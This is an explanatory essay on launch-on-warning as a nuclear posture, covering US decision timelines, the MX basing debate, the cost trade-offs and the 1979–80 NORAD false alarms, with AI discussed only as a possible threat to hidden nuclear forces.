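# Launch on warning as a hedge against AI-enabled disarming strikes

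## What launching on warning is and why a state fearing disarmament considers it

Launch on warning is the practice of firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an incoming attack and before the first enemy warhead lands. The United States has had the option in its war plans since the late 1970s. Russia probably has a similar posture. The National Security Archive (2019), a Washington research group that publishes declassified government records, finds strong hints of one in remarks Vladimir Putin made in 2018. A state that fears disarmament considers launching on warning because missiles in fixed silos are easy targets, and if it fires them in time, the attacker hits only empty silos. But nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight, so a country that fires on a mistaken report has started a nuclear war.

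The idea of launching on warning is about as old as the long-range missile. AI makes it newly relevant because some states have felt little need to fire quickly as long as they could hide their weapons, and AI may make hiding them harder.

### Second-strike capability and the ways to keep it

Nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to retaliate, which works only if a potential attacker believes that enough weapons would survive its attack for the other side to retaliate. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after a nuclear first strike "second-strike capability". A disarming strike is a first strike that aims to eliminate this capability by destroying so much of a rival's nuclear force that the rival cannot inflict unacceptable damage in return.

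Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in negotiating the New START arms treaty with Russia, describes second-strike forces as a kind of insurance policy. In *The Standstill Conundrum*, Gottemoeller (2021) explains the theory that Russian leaders know American submarines in the deep ocean would remain even if a Russian attack somehow succeeded against targets on American soil. Second-strike forces also let countries make do with small arsenals, as long as enough weapons would survive an attack and reach their targets. Britain and France size their forces to get through Moscow's missile defences rather than to match Russia's numbers.

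A state that wants to keep this ability has roughly three options. It can build survivable forces, such as submarines, mobile launchers, hardened silos, or simply more weapons than an attacker could target, which is the most dependable option and usually the most expensive. It can plan to launch on warning, firing its vulnerable missiles before the attack arrives. Or it can ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever remains.

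A large advantage of riding out an attack is that nobody has to guess whether it is real. Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that waiting gives a president more time to understand events and makes retaliation against a false alarm less likely, though it means accepting a nuclear detonation on home soil. Launching on warning would not prevent that detonation, because the incoming warheads are already in flight. A prompt launch lets a state use its missiles before they are destroyed, but it protects cities only if the prospect of it deters the attack.

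The United States combines all these approaches, with missiles in silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. The dispute over launching on warning is about missiles, because bomber crews can take off on warning and turn back if the warning proves false. A directive that President Reagan signed in 1981 told the Air Force to be ready to launch bombers this way.

### Launch on warning, launch under attack, and two kinds of warning

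Writers often use "launch under attack" as a synonym for launch on warning, and during the Cold War the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the two terms the same meaning. Their dictionary placed launch under attack "subsequent to tactical warning" and "prior to first impact". The National Security Archive, citing Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and critic of the practice, also records a stricter usage. Standing instructions gave senior commanders some authority to act before a presidential order, but required them to wait until they had confirmation of an attack, though not until they had evidence of massive destruction. Strategic Air Command, which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, called this delayed reaction a launch under attack.

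The terms have kept changing meaning. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) uses "launch on tactical warning" for a response before the first nuclear detonations and "launch under attack" only for a response after them. The Joint Chiefs' definition of launch under attack, by contrast, ends at the first detonation. One therefore cannot tell from the label alone whether a plan requires a leader to trust sensors or to wait for an explosion, which is most of what one would want to know about it.

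Warning can be strategic or tactical. Strategic warning consists of signs that an enemy is preparing to attack, such as missile units dispersing or forces moving to higher alert. Tactical warning is a sensor report that the attack is already under way. A state that preempts acts on strategic warning and must have read the enemy's intentions correctly, whereas a state that launches on warning only needs its sensors to be right about something that has already happened, which is a much narrower question. In practice, strategic warning still affects how commanders judge a sensor report. They have more reason to believe a report of a possible launch during a crisis than on a quiet day, whether or not it is true.

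### The half hour

A state uses its nuclear command and control system to detect an attack and to order or withhold a nuclear launch. This system consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications that connect a leader to the weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems in the American version.

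Infrared satellites would supply the first evidence, because they can detect the hot exhaust of a large rocket within about a minute. But the motors burn for only four to seven minutes. Once they stop, the plume is gone and ground radars have to pick up the missiles in mid-flight. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), the United States operates five such radar sites, in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, with a range of about 3,000 miles. They could detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it came from.

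Warning teams compare the two sources under a rule called dual phenomenology, which requires two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles to agree before anyone believes the warning. A fault or natural event that misleads a heat sensor should not also produce a radar echo. In a Cold War study published by the National Security Archive, analysts at the defence contractor McDonnell Douglas called the chance of matching false alarms from two such systems "infinitesimal", though the Archive's editors note that later analysts were less certain. The rule also does not physically prevent a launch. Hays thinks satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president, and Knight-Boyle notes that a president under this much time pressure could order a launch before the radars could provide any data.

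*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the most detailed public schedule, which assumes a Russian attack with land-based missiles. Knight-Boyle still draws on it to describe the present system.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the rocket plumes and pass the data to warning centres |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence that the threat is real: none, medium or high |
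| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, commanders notify the president and dial in any advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; warning teams confirm the attack and update the predicted targets |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives an order and the Pentagon's command centre checks the president's identity |
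| 18–20 | The command centre encodes and transmits the order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, target and unlock the missiles, and send the launch signals |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads begin to detonate |

Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the conference of commanders starts with junior officers, who try to establish what is happening and then bring in increasingly senior people, ending with the president if necessary. In a massive surprise attack, an officer would probably bring in the president at once. If the participants begin discussing nuclear options, the Pentagon's command centre convenes a formal decision conference. The president can choose from a book of prepared strikes, ask for something else if time allows, or wait. No adviser can veto the president's decision, and some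 may not join the call in time.

Estimates of how long the president would have to think differ. Knight-Boyle and the Congressional Research Service both report estimates of less than ten minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best after officers establish that an attack is under way. Blair's schedule suggests how both figures can be roughly right. It leaves seven minutes between the end of the first briefing and the order, but radar confirmation arrives at some point in that time, so a president who insists on hearing from both kinds of sensor would have between two and seven minutes left.

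The coded launch order is only about 150 characters long, and the command centre could send it within a minute of receiving the president's instruction. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers, and the missiles fire if just two crews turn their keys, so refusals by the other three would not stop the launch. These missiles can leave their silos as little as two minutes after the order reaches the crews. Submarines need about fifteen minutes, but their launch is less urgent because the attacker does not know where they are. The schedule is tight because the land-based missiles have to launch before warheads hit the silos and the command system. By Blair's figures, even if every step goes to plan, the last missile leaves at minute 27, which is also the earliest a warhead might land.

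An attack from the sea could leave too little time for this schedule. The Congressional Research Service puts the flight time of missiles from Russian territory at around 30 minutes and says that missiles fired from submarines closer to the American coast might arrive in half that time. On Blair's timetable, the first explosions would then come at about minute 15, when the president has had the first briefing but has not yet given an order. Some of the earlier steps could presumably go faster, though not by much. Blair adds that cruise missiles from stealthy submarines off the coast would probably escape detection until they reached their targets.

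Submarine missiles are especially useful for decapitation, an attack on the leaders or command posts that can order retaliation. A mid-1981 Pentagon study, published by the National Security Archive, found that even with US forces already on full alert, the first attacks on the command system would come only 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface. No combination of equipment and procedure was fast enough to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order in that time. The Reagan administration then spent heavily on the command system, so the finding does not describe today's equipment, but submarines can still fire from close to their targets. Launch on warning is therefore most useful against an attack that takes half an hour to arrive, and much less useful against one that starts by killing the person who must order the launch.

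### Having the capability and relying on it

A state can launch on warning if its sensors, communications and missiles are fast enough for it to launch before the incoming warheads arrive. It relies on launching on warning if too little would survive an attack for it to retaliate any other way. The Biden administration's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* says that the United States can launch while under nuclear attack but "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response", because its forces can withstand an initial attack. Reagan's 1981 directive made much the same distinction, and added that Soviet planners should remain very unsure what the United States would actually do.

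Uncertainty about whether a state would launch on warning is useful even to a government that never means to do so. An attacker who cannot be sure the silos will still be full has less to gain from striking them. Hays describes American policy as deliberately ambiguous on this point, with operational plans that include elements of prompt launch, delayed launch and riding out an attack.

Critics doubt that the distinction would hold in a real emergency. In a passage Knight-Boyle quotes, William Perry, a former US defence secretary, and Tom Collina argue that the whole structure pushes a president towards launching, because the missiles are on high alert and vulnerable, and the choice looks like use them or lose them. Defenders of the posture reply, in the Congressional Research Service's summary, that a president can always wait for more information and would be unlikely to take ambiguous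 data for an all-out attack. This is a fair point about the United States, since a president who waits may lose the silo-based missiles but will still have the submarines. It is much weaker for a state that keeps most of its weapons where an attacker can find them, because by waiting it could lose the ability to retaliate at all.

AI might give more states reason to fear being disarmed. An AI-enabled disarming strike would be a first strike in which AI supplied what attackers have so far lacked, chiefly the ability to find hidden or moving weapons fast enough to hit them. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that systems able to locate mobile launchers and submerged submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate. Gottemoeller expected in 2021 that concealment would fail for all the major nuclear powers in 20 or 25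 years. She also thought that hitting a large mobile force in real time would remain extraordinarily difficult, but observed that military planners prepare for a disarming strike without knowing how real the danger is. If hiding does stop working, the use-or-lose pressure that now applies to silos would spread to every weapon a state owns. Launching on warning would then be appealing because a missile that has already left is safe even from an attacker who knew exactly where it stood. A state can adopt the posture with the missiles and submarines it already has by adding sensors, fast communications and well-drilled crews, which is cheaper than building a new survivable force and probably quicker. But its ability to retaliate would then depend on receiving a true warning in time, and a false warning could lead it to launch by mistake.

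## The American choice between launch under attack and survivable missile basing

The United States faced this choice in the 1970s and early 1980s, when Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to threaten American Minuteman silos. It could spend tens of billions of dollars on hiding a new missile, or it could spend a few billion on better sensors and communications and plan to fire its missiles from their silos before Soviet warheads arrived. Officials mostly called the cheaper plan launch under attack. The government included launch under attack in its war plan but declined to depend on it, and it never built the hiding places for the new missile.

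### From McNamara's refusal to Nitze's three alternatives

The idea had reached the White House by 1959. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who advised President Eisenhower, explained in a briefing that infrared sensors could give enough warning to fire missiles before an attack destroyed them. A year later, a planning paper for the National Security Council accepted putting bombers in the air on warning, but expressed doubt that anyone should fire missiles solely because a warning system had reported an attack.

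Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, seems to have been hostile to launch on warning. In an account that the National Security Archive reproduces, one witness later recalled General Bernard Schriever telling McNamara in about 1962 that infrared satellites would let the United States launch on warning. According to the witness, McNamara replied furiously that it would never do so while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant buying 10,000 Minuteman missiles. If the account is accurate, McNamara preferred to guarantee retaliation by having more missiles, though he stopped at 1,000. He also turned down the satellites in August 1962, partly because he thought hardened silos had made early warning less important.

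That was a reasonable position as long as the silos could survive an attack. By 1969 the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-9, a missile large enough to worry American planners, and the Nixon administration wanted to defend the silos with interceptor missiles. Some opponents of the interceptors, apparently including Senator Albert Gore Sr., suggested launching on warning instead. In a White House briefing paper, the analyst Lawrence Lynn dismissed this as "dangerous and irresponsible". Lynn reported that half of the initial alerts from one type of long-range radar were false, but expected the new infrared satellites to produce only about one false alarm a year. That helps to explain why launching on warning kept being proposed, though even one false alarm a year is a lot if officers have to treat each alarm as a possible reason to start a nuclear war.

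In 1970 Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation at the arms talks with Moscow, considered what the United States could do if the Soviet Union put several accurate warheads on each SS-9 missile. He thought it could acquire a first-strike capability of its own, adopt launch on warning, or give up land-based missiles and move entirely to sea. He considered launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis but conceded that Washington might be forced into it. He did not list the option of keeping the missiles on land and making them hard to find, which would occupy the government for most of the next decade.

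### What the cheaper option would have cost

In 1976 Congress declared that the MX, a large new missile with ten warheads, must have a survivable base on land. The vulnerability of the existing silos was disputed. Medalia (1981), in *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability*, reported that many Americans thought the Soviet Union could destroy perhaps 90 per cent of the country's land-based missiles in a first strike, either already or within a few years. Sceptics pointed out that neither side had ever fired a missile over the North Pole, where unmeasured variations in gravity and magnetism might send warheads off course. They also doubted that thousands of warheads could arrive on a precise schedule in an attack that nobody could fully rehearse, especially since early explosions might destroy or deflect later warheads. The Air Force replied that twenty years of measurements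 had dealt with the accuracy problem. Others argued that the true figure mattered less than it seemed, because deterrence depended on what Soviet leaders believed they could do.

The fullest public comparison of the remedies is *MX Missile Basing* (1981), by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions. The study examined eleven ways of basing the missile, found five that looked feasible, and declined to recommend any of them. It estimated the cost of each survivable option under the same requirement, that 100 missiles should be available after a Soviet attack. The costs below cover buying each system and running it for about ten years, in fiscal 1980 dollars. They omit the fifth feasible option, which added interceptor missiles to the shelters.

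| Option | Main components | Cost ($ billion) | How long the force could last after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed shelters | 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters | 43 | Many months |
| Small submarines | 204 missiles on 51 submarines | 39 | One to four months |
| Aircraft on ground alert | 150 missiles on 75 aircraft | About 40 | Five to eight hours, if the attack also hit the airfields |
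| Launch under attack | Missiles in existing silos, with better warning and communications | About 20 | Not at all |

President Carter chose the shelter scheme. Each missile would have had a cluster of 23 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah, and trucks would have moved it among them along with 22 decoys. An attacker who could not tell the missile from the decoys would have had to hit all 4,600 shelters. But the Soviet Union could have responded by building more warheads. OTA estimated that a plausible Soviet force in 1990 would require 8,250 shelters and 360 missiles, at a cost of $62 billion, and that the cost could reach $83 billion by 1995. Construction would have taken so long that American officials would have had to decide how many shelters to build before they knew how many warheads the Soviet Union was building.

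The cost of launch under attack did not rise with the size of the Soviet arsenal, because the silos would have been empty when the warheads arrived, however many there were. It would also have had almost no effect on the landscape, whereas the shelters threatened to ruin thousands of square miles of rangeland.

The headline saving of $20 billion probably understates the attraction of launch under attack for a country that already has missiles, because about half the cost of each scheme would have gone on things other than hiding missiles, including the MX itself. OTA estimated that a shelter scheme using existing Minuteman missiles would still have cost $36 billion. The warning and communications equipment for launch under attack would have cost only "several billion", and the United States would have wanted some of it anyway. Survivable basing might therefore cost such a country five or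 ten times as much as launching on warning.

### Keeping the warning alive for half an hour

The money would have gone mostly on making the warning system hard to blind. OTA assumed that any single component could be destroyed by a determined attacker, so it proposed several kinds that would fail in different ways:

- Infrared satellites in unusually high orbits, where a Soviet interceptor would need about 18 hours to reach them and a Soviet satellite parked nearby would have no innocent explanation.
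- Radars on land or at sea, some with their own missile defences, and aircraft carrying radar or infrared sensors.
- Rockets that could carry an infrared sensor above the atmosphere within minutes and watch the approaching warheads for about 20 minutes before falling back.
- Detectors that would register nuclear explosions on American soil.

Airborne command posts would collect the data and pass a launch order to the silos by radio or satellite. OTA judged that with enough money the United States could make this equipment extremely difficult to disrupt. An attempt to disrupt it would take hours and would be a strong sign of war.

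The study then worked through several imaginary attacks minute by minute. In the mildest, the Soviet Union fires 50 large missiles. Satellites count the launches almost at once and show by minute 5 that the target is the central United States. By minute 10 the president is in contact with the command posts. At minute 15 the aircraft, radars and rocket-borne sensor all show about 500 warheads heading for three of the six Minuteman bases. The president decides at minute 20, and the warheads arrive at minute 30. The president might hold fire, because half the missiles are not under attack, or send 50 warheads against Soviet silos while American embassies explain that the response is meant to be limited. An attack with more than 2,000 warheads on all six bases follows the same schedule.

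In a harder case, the attack begins with submarine-launched missiles that destroy the ground command posts, radars and airfields in the middle of the country. A nuclear explosion high above the eastern states at minute 7 disrupts some radio and telephone links. A command aircraft already in flight takes over, other aircraft and the rocket confirm the main attack at minute 15, and the president, still alive in Washington, orders the launch at minute 20.

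If the submarines also fire at Washington, the first warheads arrive at about minute 10. OTA described two possible outcomes. In one, the command aircraft loses contact with the president, and the missiles stay in their silos until the attack destroys them. In the other, the president has been on the line since minute 5 and has said what to do if Washington is destroyed. Detectors confirm explosions there at minute 12, and the aircraft's crew carries out the order at minute 15. The equipment works equally well in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether someone with legal authority gave an order in the first few minutes.

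These schedules describe a system that the government had not yet built, as OTA made clear. They also assume that the sensors agree and that the president decides promptly. OTA estimated that the time available for a decision would be at most 20 minutes and could be zero.

### Pindown

An attacker might also use a pindown attack to stop the missiles from leaving, exploding nuclear weapons high above the silo fields to destroy or disable any that flew through. Strategic Air Command worried about this in 1968. Its planners thought firing on warning was the best military answer but considered it "politically unacceptable", according to a command history that the National Security Archive obtained.

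OTA concluded that pindown was not an important threat to MX missiles in silos. The explosions would take place at about 300,000 feet, where there is almost no air to carry a blast wave, so the damage would come from X-rays. These could vaporise a missile's outer surface so violently that the recoil sent a shock through its body, or upset its guidance electronics. But because the corridors above the Minuteman fields were large and the MX was to be much more resistant to X-rays than Minuteman, the attacker would have to set off hundreds of megatons every minute for 15 to 20 minutes. Much of that total of several thousand megatons would have to come from submarines that had other urgent targets.

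However, the result depends heavily on geography. OTA calculated that pinning down missiles in the more compact shelter area would take only about a tenth as much explosive power. A state with a few small missile fields, or with missiles that cannot withstand much radiation, could not safely assume that the American conclusion applies to it.

### Who gives the order if Washington is gone

OTA identified three ways to handle a surprise attack that killed the president before a launch decision. One was to accept that launch under attack would fail in that case and leave retaliation to submarines, bombers and cruise missiles. The reasoning was that a Soviet Union willing to destroy the American leadership would have chosen total war, and the surviving weapons would be enough for that.

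Alternatively, the president could choose responses to various attacks in advance, and the crew of a command aircraft would carry them out unless the president intervened. The instructions could be encrypted so that not even the crew knew them. To frustrate spies, the president might specify only the probability of each response and change the probabilities from day to day.

Authority to launch could instead pass to the crew. OTA mentioned a proposal to build missiles that could be disarmed in flight, so that a president who turned out to be alive could overrule the crew. The United States has never fitted such a device to its operational missiles.

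OTA regarded the choice as political and did not pursue it further. The last two arrangements would close the gap, but at considerable risk, because they would allow a launch without a president whenever sensors indicated an attack and communications with Washington failed. Communications can fail for reasons other than an attack. The first arrangement avoids this danger but makes striking Washington first an obvious way to defeat launch under attack.

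OTA also worried less that random sensor faults would cause a false launch than that people would, by making mistakes that look exactly like a real attack. Its example was an operator loading the wrong tape into a computer, which is close to what had happened at the American warning centre in November 1979. OTA saw no way to put an upper limit on the probability of such an error.

Even if everything worked, missiles that depend on launch under attack would be launched or destroyed within half an hour, so the president could not hold them back to threaten further retaliation or to bargain over an end to the fighting. In Medalia's account, supporters had a fair reply, which was that the United States could fire its vulnerable missiles and keep more of its submarine missiles in reserve. OTA added that waiting would not necessarily bring better information, since the first few minutes of sensor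 data might be the most complete information available for some time. Both replies assume that a country has other forces it can hold in reserve.

### The argument inside the government

A 1978 Pentagon review of the land-based missile force, published by the National Security Archive, found that the threat of launching under attack could make Soviet leaders less confident of a successful first strike. But it rejected the tactic as "not a viable alternative for modernizing the ICBM force". To rely on it with confidence, the government would need a way to transfer authority quickly to a well-briefed successor if the president could not be reached. The president and every possible successor would also have to know the warning system thoroughly. The analysts accepted that a president could decide in a few minutes, but thought policy should not require it.

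Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, took a position somewhere in the middle. In 1970, as an adviser at the arms talks, he had argued that the ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". As secretary he told officials to begin carrying out recommendations that described launch under attack as "an interim measure designed to strengthen deterrence" that could not replace efforts to make the missiles less vulnerable. The recommended option would use only land-based missiles and be ready in 1981 or 1982. Planners apparently moved faster, because a Minuteman-only option entered the war plan on 1 October 1979.

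That winter, Richard Garwin, a physicist and government science adviser, argued in *International Security* that launch under attack could strengthen deterrence while the silos remained vulnerable. Medalia cites the article when listing decisions the government would have to make beforehand, such as how many missiles to fire in response to an attack of a given size, which targets to hit, and whether to arm the missiles before launch or in flight. Supporters also claimed that a large, coordinated salvo would be harder for Soviet missile defences to stop than a few surviving missiles fired at different times, and that it could destroy air defences in the bombers' path. They asked why, if Soviet weapons had created the problem, Americans should spend tens of billions of dollars on a solution that Moscow would find comfortable.

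William Odom, an army officer on the White House national security staff, wanted the launch-under-attack option removed as soon as it appeared. In a memorandum that the National Security Archive released in 2019, he argued that the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that the missiles were under attack. He also thought the targets were badly chosen. They were Soviet silos, which would already be empty, and some conventional forces, so the strike would do little to limit damage and might provoke a much larger Soviet response. If the president then ordered a bigger attack, explosions from the first salvo could destroy many of the American warheads that followed. The memorandum probably went no further than Odom's superior. His objection to the targets has held up better than OTA's remark that a delayed attack would also face empty silos. A president who waits can at least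 look for other targets, while one who uses a prepared option in the first 20 minutes is mostly limited to the targets planners have already chosen.

Fred Iklé had called launching on warning "accident prone" at a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, when he headed the government's arms control agency. He repeated the warning in a 1980 newspaper article on the growing risk of accidental war, and soon afterwards became a senior Pentagon official under Reagan. John Steinbruner, of the Brookings Institution, criticized the option in *Scientific American* in 1984, as hints accumulated that it had become part of Pentagon policy. His work in those years dealt largely with the weakness of the command system, which he considered a more serious problem than the weakness of the silos.

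A mid-1981 Pentagon study of the command system supported that concern. It judged the probability of reliably carrying out a launch under attack to be "extremely low", whether the attack came as a surprise or during a full alert. OTA's more hopeful assessment from the same year is compatible with this finding because it described equipment the country might buy, while the Pentagon study described the existing system. By 1981, launch under attack had been an option in the U.S. war plan for nearly two years, although the government's own analysts did not expect it to work against a well-planned attack.

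### Uncertainty as a deterrent

Launch under attack might fail, but it could still be useful if Soviet planners could not be sure that it would. This argument had appealed to American officials for years. Gerard Smith, who led the delegation at the 1970 arms talks, granted that Soviet uncertainty might have "some deterrent value" but feared that a mistaken view of American policy would do more harm. He therefore quoted the defence secretary's hope that no administration would ever adopt such a strategy. By 1975, however, Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep Moscow uncertain, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, said it was no disadvantage to appear irrational on this point. That same year, analysts at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, recommended that the government acquire the capability for its deterrent value but avoid announcing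 the policy.

Reagan's 1981 directive, NSDD-13, then made uncertainty official policy. It ruled out relying on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner" but left the option open. A hypothetical example shows why this appealed to planners. Suppose an attack would destroy 900 of 1,000 missiles in their silos if the United States rode it out, leaving 100 to retaliate. If the attacker thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the United States will fire all 1,000 first, the expected number rises to 325. In general, a small chance of a prompt launch can matter more to the attacker than an expensive improvement in the number of silos that survive. The practical benefit for the United States was smaller than this suggests, because its submarines could already inflict terrible damage after any attack on the silos.

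To keep an adversary unsure whether it would launch under attack, a government must also leave little doubt that it could. Medalia noted that Soviet leaders would judge the threat by American sensors, communications and procedures, whatever Washington said in public. The missiles therefore have to be ready, and the crews have to practise. Bruce Blair recalled rehearsing launch on warning about a hundred times as a missile officer between 1972 and 1974, years before the option formally entered the war plan. A government that is bluffing has to accept many of the same risks as one that means it, since a frightened president would have the equipment and prepared orders available in either case. A president who has privately decided to wait removes much of the danger, but only while he remains in office and sticks to that decision.

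Critics also expected the Soviet Union to copy the posture, so that a false alarm could lead either country to fire. Intelligence reports to Carter indicated that as much as 70 per cent of the Soviet land-based force might be ready to launch in about three minutes. Blair concluded that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy, but Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, maintains that the Soviet Union never had such a posture. There is also no good evidence that American ambiguity pushed the Soviet Union towards launch on warning, since Soviet officials had already been discussing the idea at the arms talks in 1970.

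### Where the MX went, and what policy is now

Reagan cancelled the desert shelters in October 1981. Congress then refused to pay for his next proposal, to pack the silos so closely that exploding warheads would interfere with one another. In 1983 a commission led by Scowcroft recommended putting 100 missiles in existing silos, arguing that the land-based missiles, bombers and submarines protected each other because no attacker could destroy them all at once. Congress allowed only 50. The Air Force installed them in former Minuteman silos in Wyoming from 1986 and had retired them all by 2005.

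The country had therefore bought the missile without the survivable base meant to justify it. OTA had treated new missiles in undefended silos as workable only if the government was prepared to launch them under attack. In practice, Washington left them vulnerable, improved its command system and relied on its submarines. Meanwhile, during the 1980s, planners expanded the "interim measure" from a Minuteman-only option into a major attack that also used bombers and submarine missiles, after Strategic Air Command persuaded Brown that the smaller version could not meet the war plan's objectives.

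American policy on launch under attack changed little after the Cold War. As a presidential candidate in 2000, George W. Bush called the ability to launch within minutes of warning an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation". But Burr (2001) pointed out in *Launch on Warning* that since 1996 defence legislation had prohibited the executive from taking missiles off alert, so Bush could not have acted alone. Barack Obama told the Pentagon to reduce the role of launch under attack in its planning. Neither president removed the capability. The 2022 policy review kept the capability but did not rely on it, and by Hays's account it was still in the plans in 2026.

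### The price comparison in 2026

The Air Force is replacing its Minuteman missiles with the Sentinel, which will also be based in fixed silos. Hadley (2026), in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*, reports that the Air Force plans to build 450 new silos to replace the old ones one for one, up to 120 of them on land it does not yet own. Officials blame the programme's cost overruns mainly on this kind of construction rather than on the missile.

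The last official estimate of Sentinel's total cost was about $141 billion, from a Pentagon review in July 2024, 81 per cent above the 2020 estimate. That figure is out of date because the Air Force decided in 2025 to dig new silos. The 2024 review also cancelled the programme's formal approval for full development. Losey (2026), in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*, reported that the Pentagon expected to decide on a new approval by the end of 2026. A replacement cost estimate was not ready when Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* appeared. On 5 December, Wolfe (2026), in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*, reported that the approval was close.

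For the survivable part of the force, the Navy is buying twelve Columbia-class submarines, which the Government Accountability Office estimated in 2024 would cost roughly $130 billion. In 2021, it estimated that the first five of a new generation of infrared warning satellites would cost about $14 billion. These totals are only roughly comparable because they come from different years and do not all treat inflation the same way. OTA's $40 billion for a survivable MX force would be roughly $120 billion to $160 billion in today's money, depending on the price index. That is close to the cost of the submarines.

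The United States is paying for all three, so it is no longer choosing between them. It would want the satellites even if it gave up prompt launch, because bomber crews and the president also need warning. The choice is more real for a state that already has missiles in silos and must decide whether to add a warning network or a submarine fleet. At American prices, the submarines would cost about nine times as much as the satellites. But to rely on warning, the state would also need radars and a command system that could survive the first few minutes of an attack, which the Pentagon found lacking in 1981.

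## The NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980

A country that plans to launch on warning needs warnings that are accurate as well as fast. On 9 November 1979, less than six weeks after the launch option entered the American war plan, screens at the main US command posts falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack. More false warnings appeared in May and June 1980. As far as the released records show, nobody came close to firing a missile.

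The screens belonged to a network centred on the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian organisation with a command post inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. NORAD's computers analysed the sensor data and passed the results to Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre, and a backup centre in Maryland. The infrared satellites and the newest coastal radars also sent their data directly to all four posts. All other sensors reported only to NORAD, so the other three posts relied on NORAD's computers for that information.

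### How often the alarms came

After the June alarms, two members of the Senate Armed Services Committee investigated. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes three levels of telephone conference. In a missile display conference, duty officers at the four posts compare what they can see. If NORAD's commander thinks there may be a threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts measures to protect bombers and command aircraft. A missile attack conference brings in the president. The senators counted the conferences as follows.

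| Conference | What prompted it | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Heat signals and sensor changes that were neither threatening nor ambiguous launches | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Detections that might threaten North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | A threat that NORAD or the Pentagon could not dismiss at the lower level | 2 | 2 |
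| Missile attack | A threat that persisted | 0 | 0 |

Officers therefore had to consider a possible threat about every five days in 1979, and every two or three days in early 1980. The much larger routine figures are not a count of near-disasters, because satellites sensitive enough not to miss a launch also pick up other sources of heat. The table probably omits false messages that came from NORAD's own computers and communications equipment, since NORAD kept no record of them until June 1980. Its spokesmen thought they occurred two or three times a year.

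The four threat assessment conferences had different causes. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. Simulated data caused the November 1979 conference, and a faulty chip caused the one in June 1980. The March 1980 conference followed a real launch. Odom (1980) told the White House in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the Soviet Union had fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands as a training exercise, and that the projected path of one fanned out over Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Dual phenomenology helps little in such a case, because satellites and radars can correctly agree that missiles are in flight while officers still have to work out where they are going.

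### 9 November 1979

NORAD was testing new software for its main warning computers, the 427M system. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test was to simulate World War III on an off-line backup system, with hundreds of artificial launch messages. The simulated attack somehow reached the live display and, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, stayed on the operational side of the system for three minutes.

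NORAD's computers were designed to pass warnings on automatically, so the same attack appeared at Strategic Air Command and in the Pentagon. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described what happened next in a memorandum to President Carter, which Odom prepared for forwarding in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The staff at NORAD could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. The Pentagon's duty director convened a threat assessment conference.

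Within 60 seconds, officers in the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command had noticed a problem, because they could compare NORAD's picture with data coming directly from the sensors. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the infrared satellites had reported no launches and the radars had detected no missiles, and both systems were working. NORAD's own staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute.

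Brown wrote that the conference conclusively dismissed the attack less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation counts eight minutes from when the test data appeared to NORAD's formal judgement, and the different starting points may explain some of the gap. Both figures are long compared with Blair's launch schedule, in which warning teams report their confidence by minute 4. The officers had good reasons for doubt well before they were ready to give a formal answer.

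By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, from three bases according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a nuclear war, had also taken off from Andrews Air Force Base, without the president or the defence secretary.

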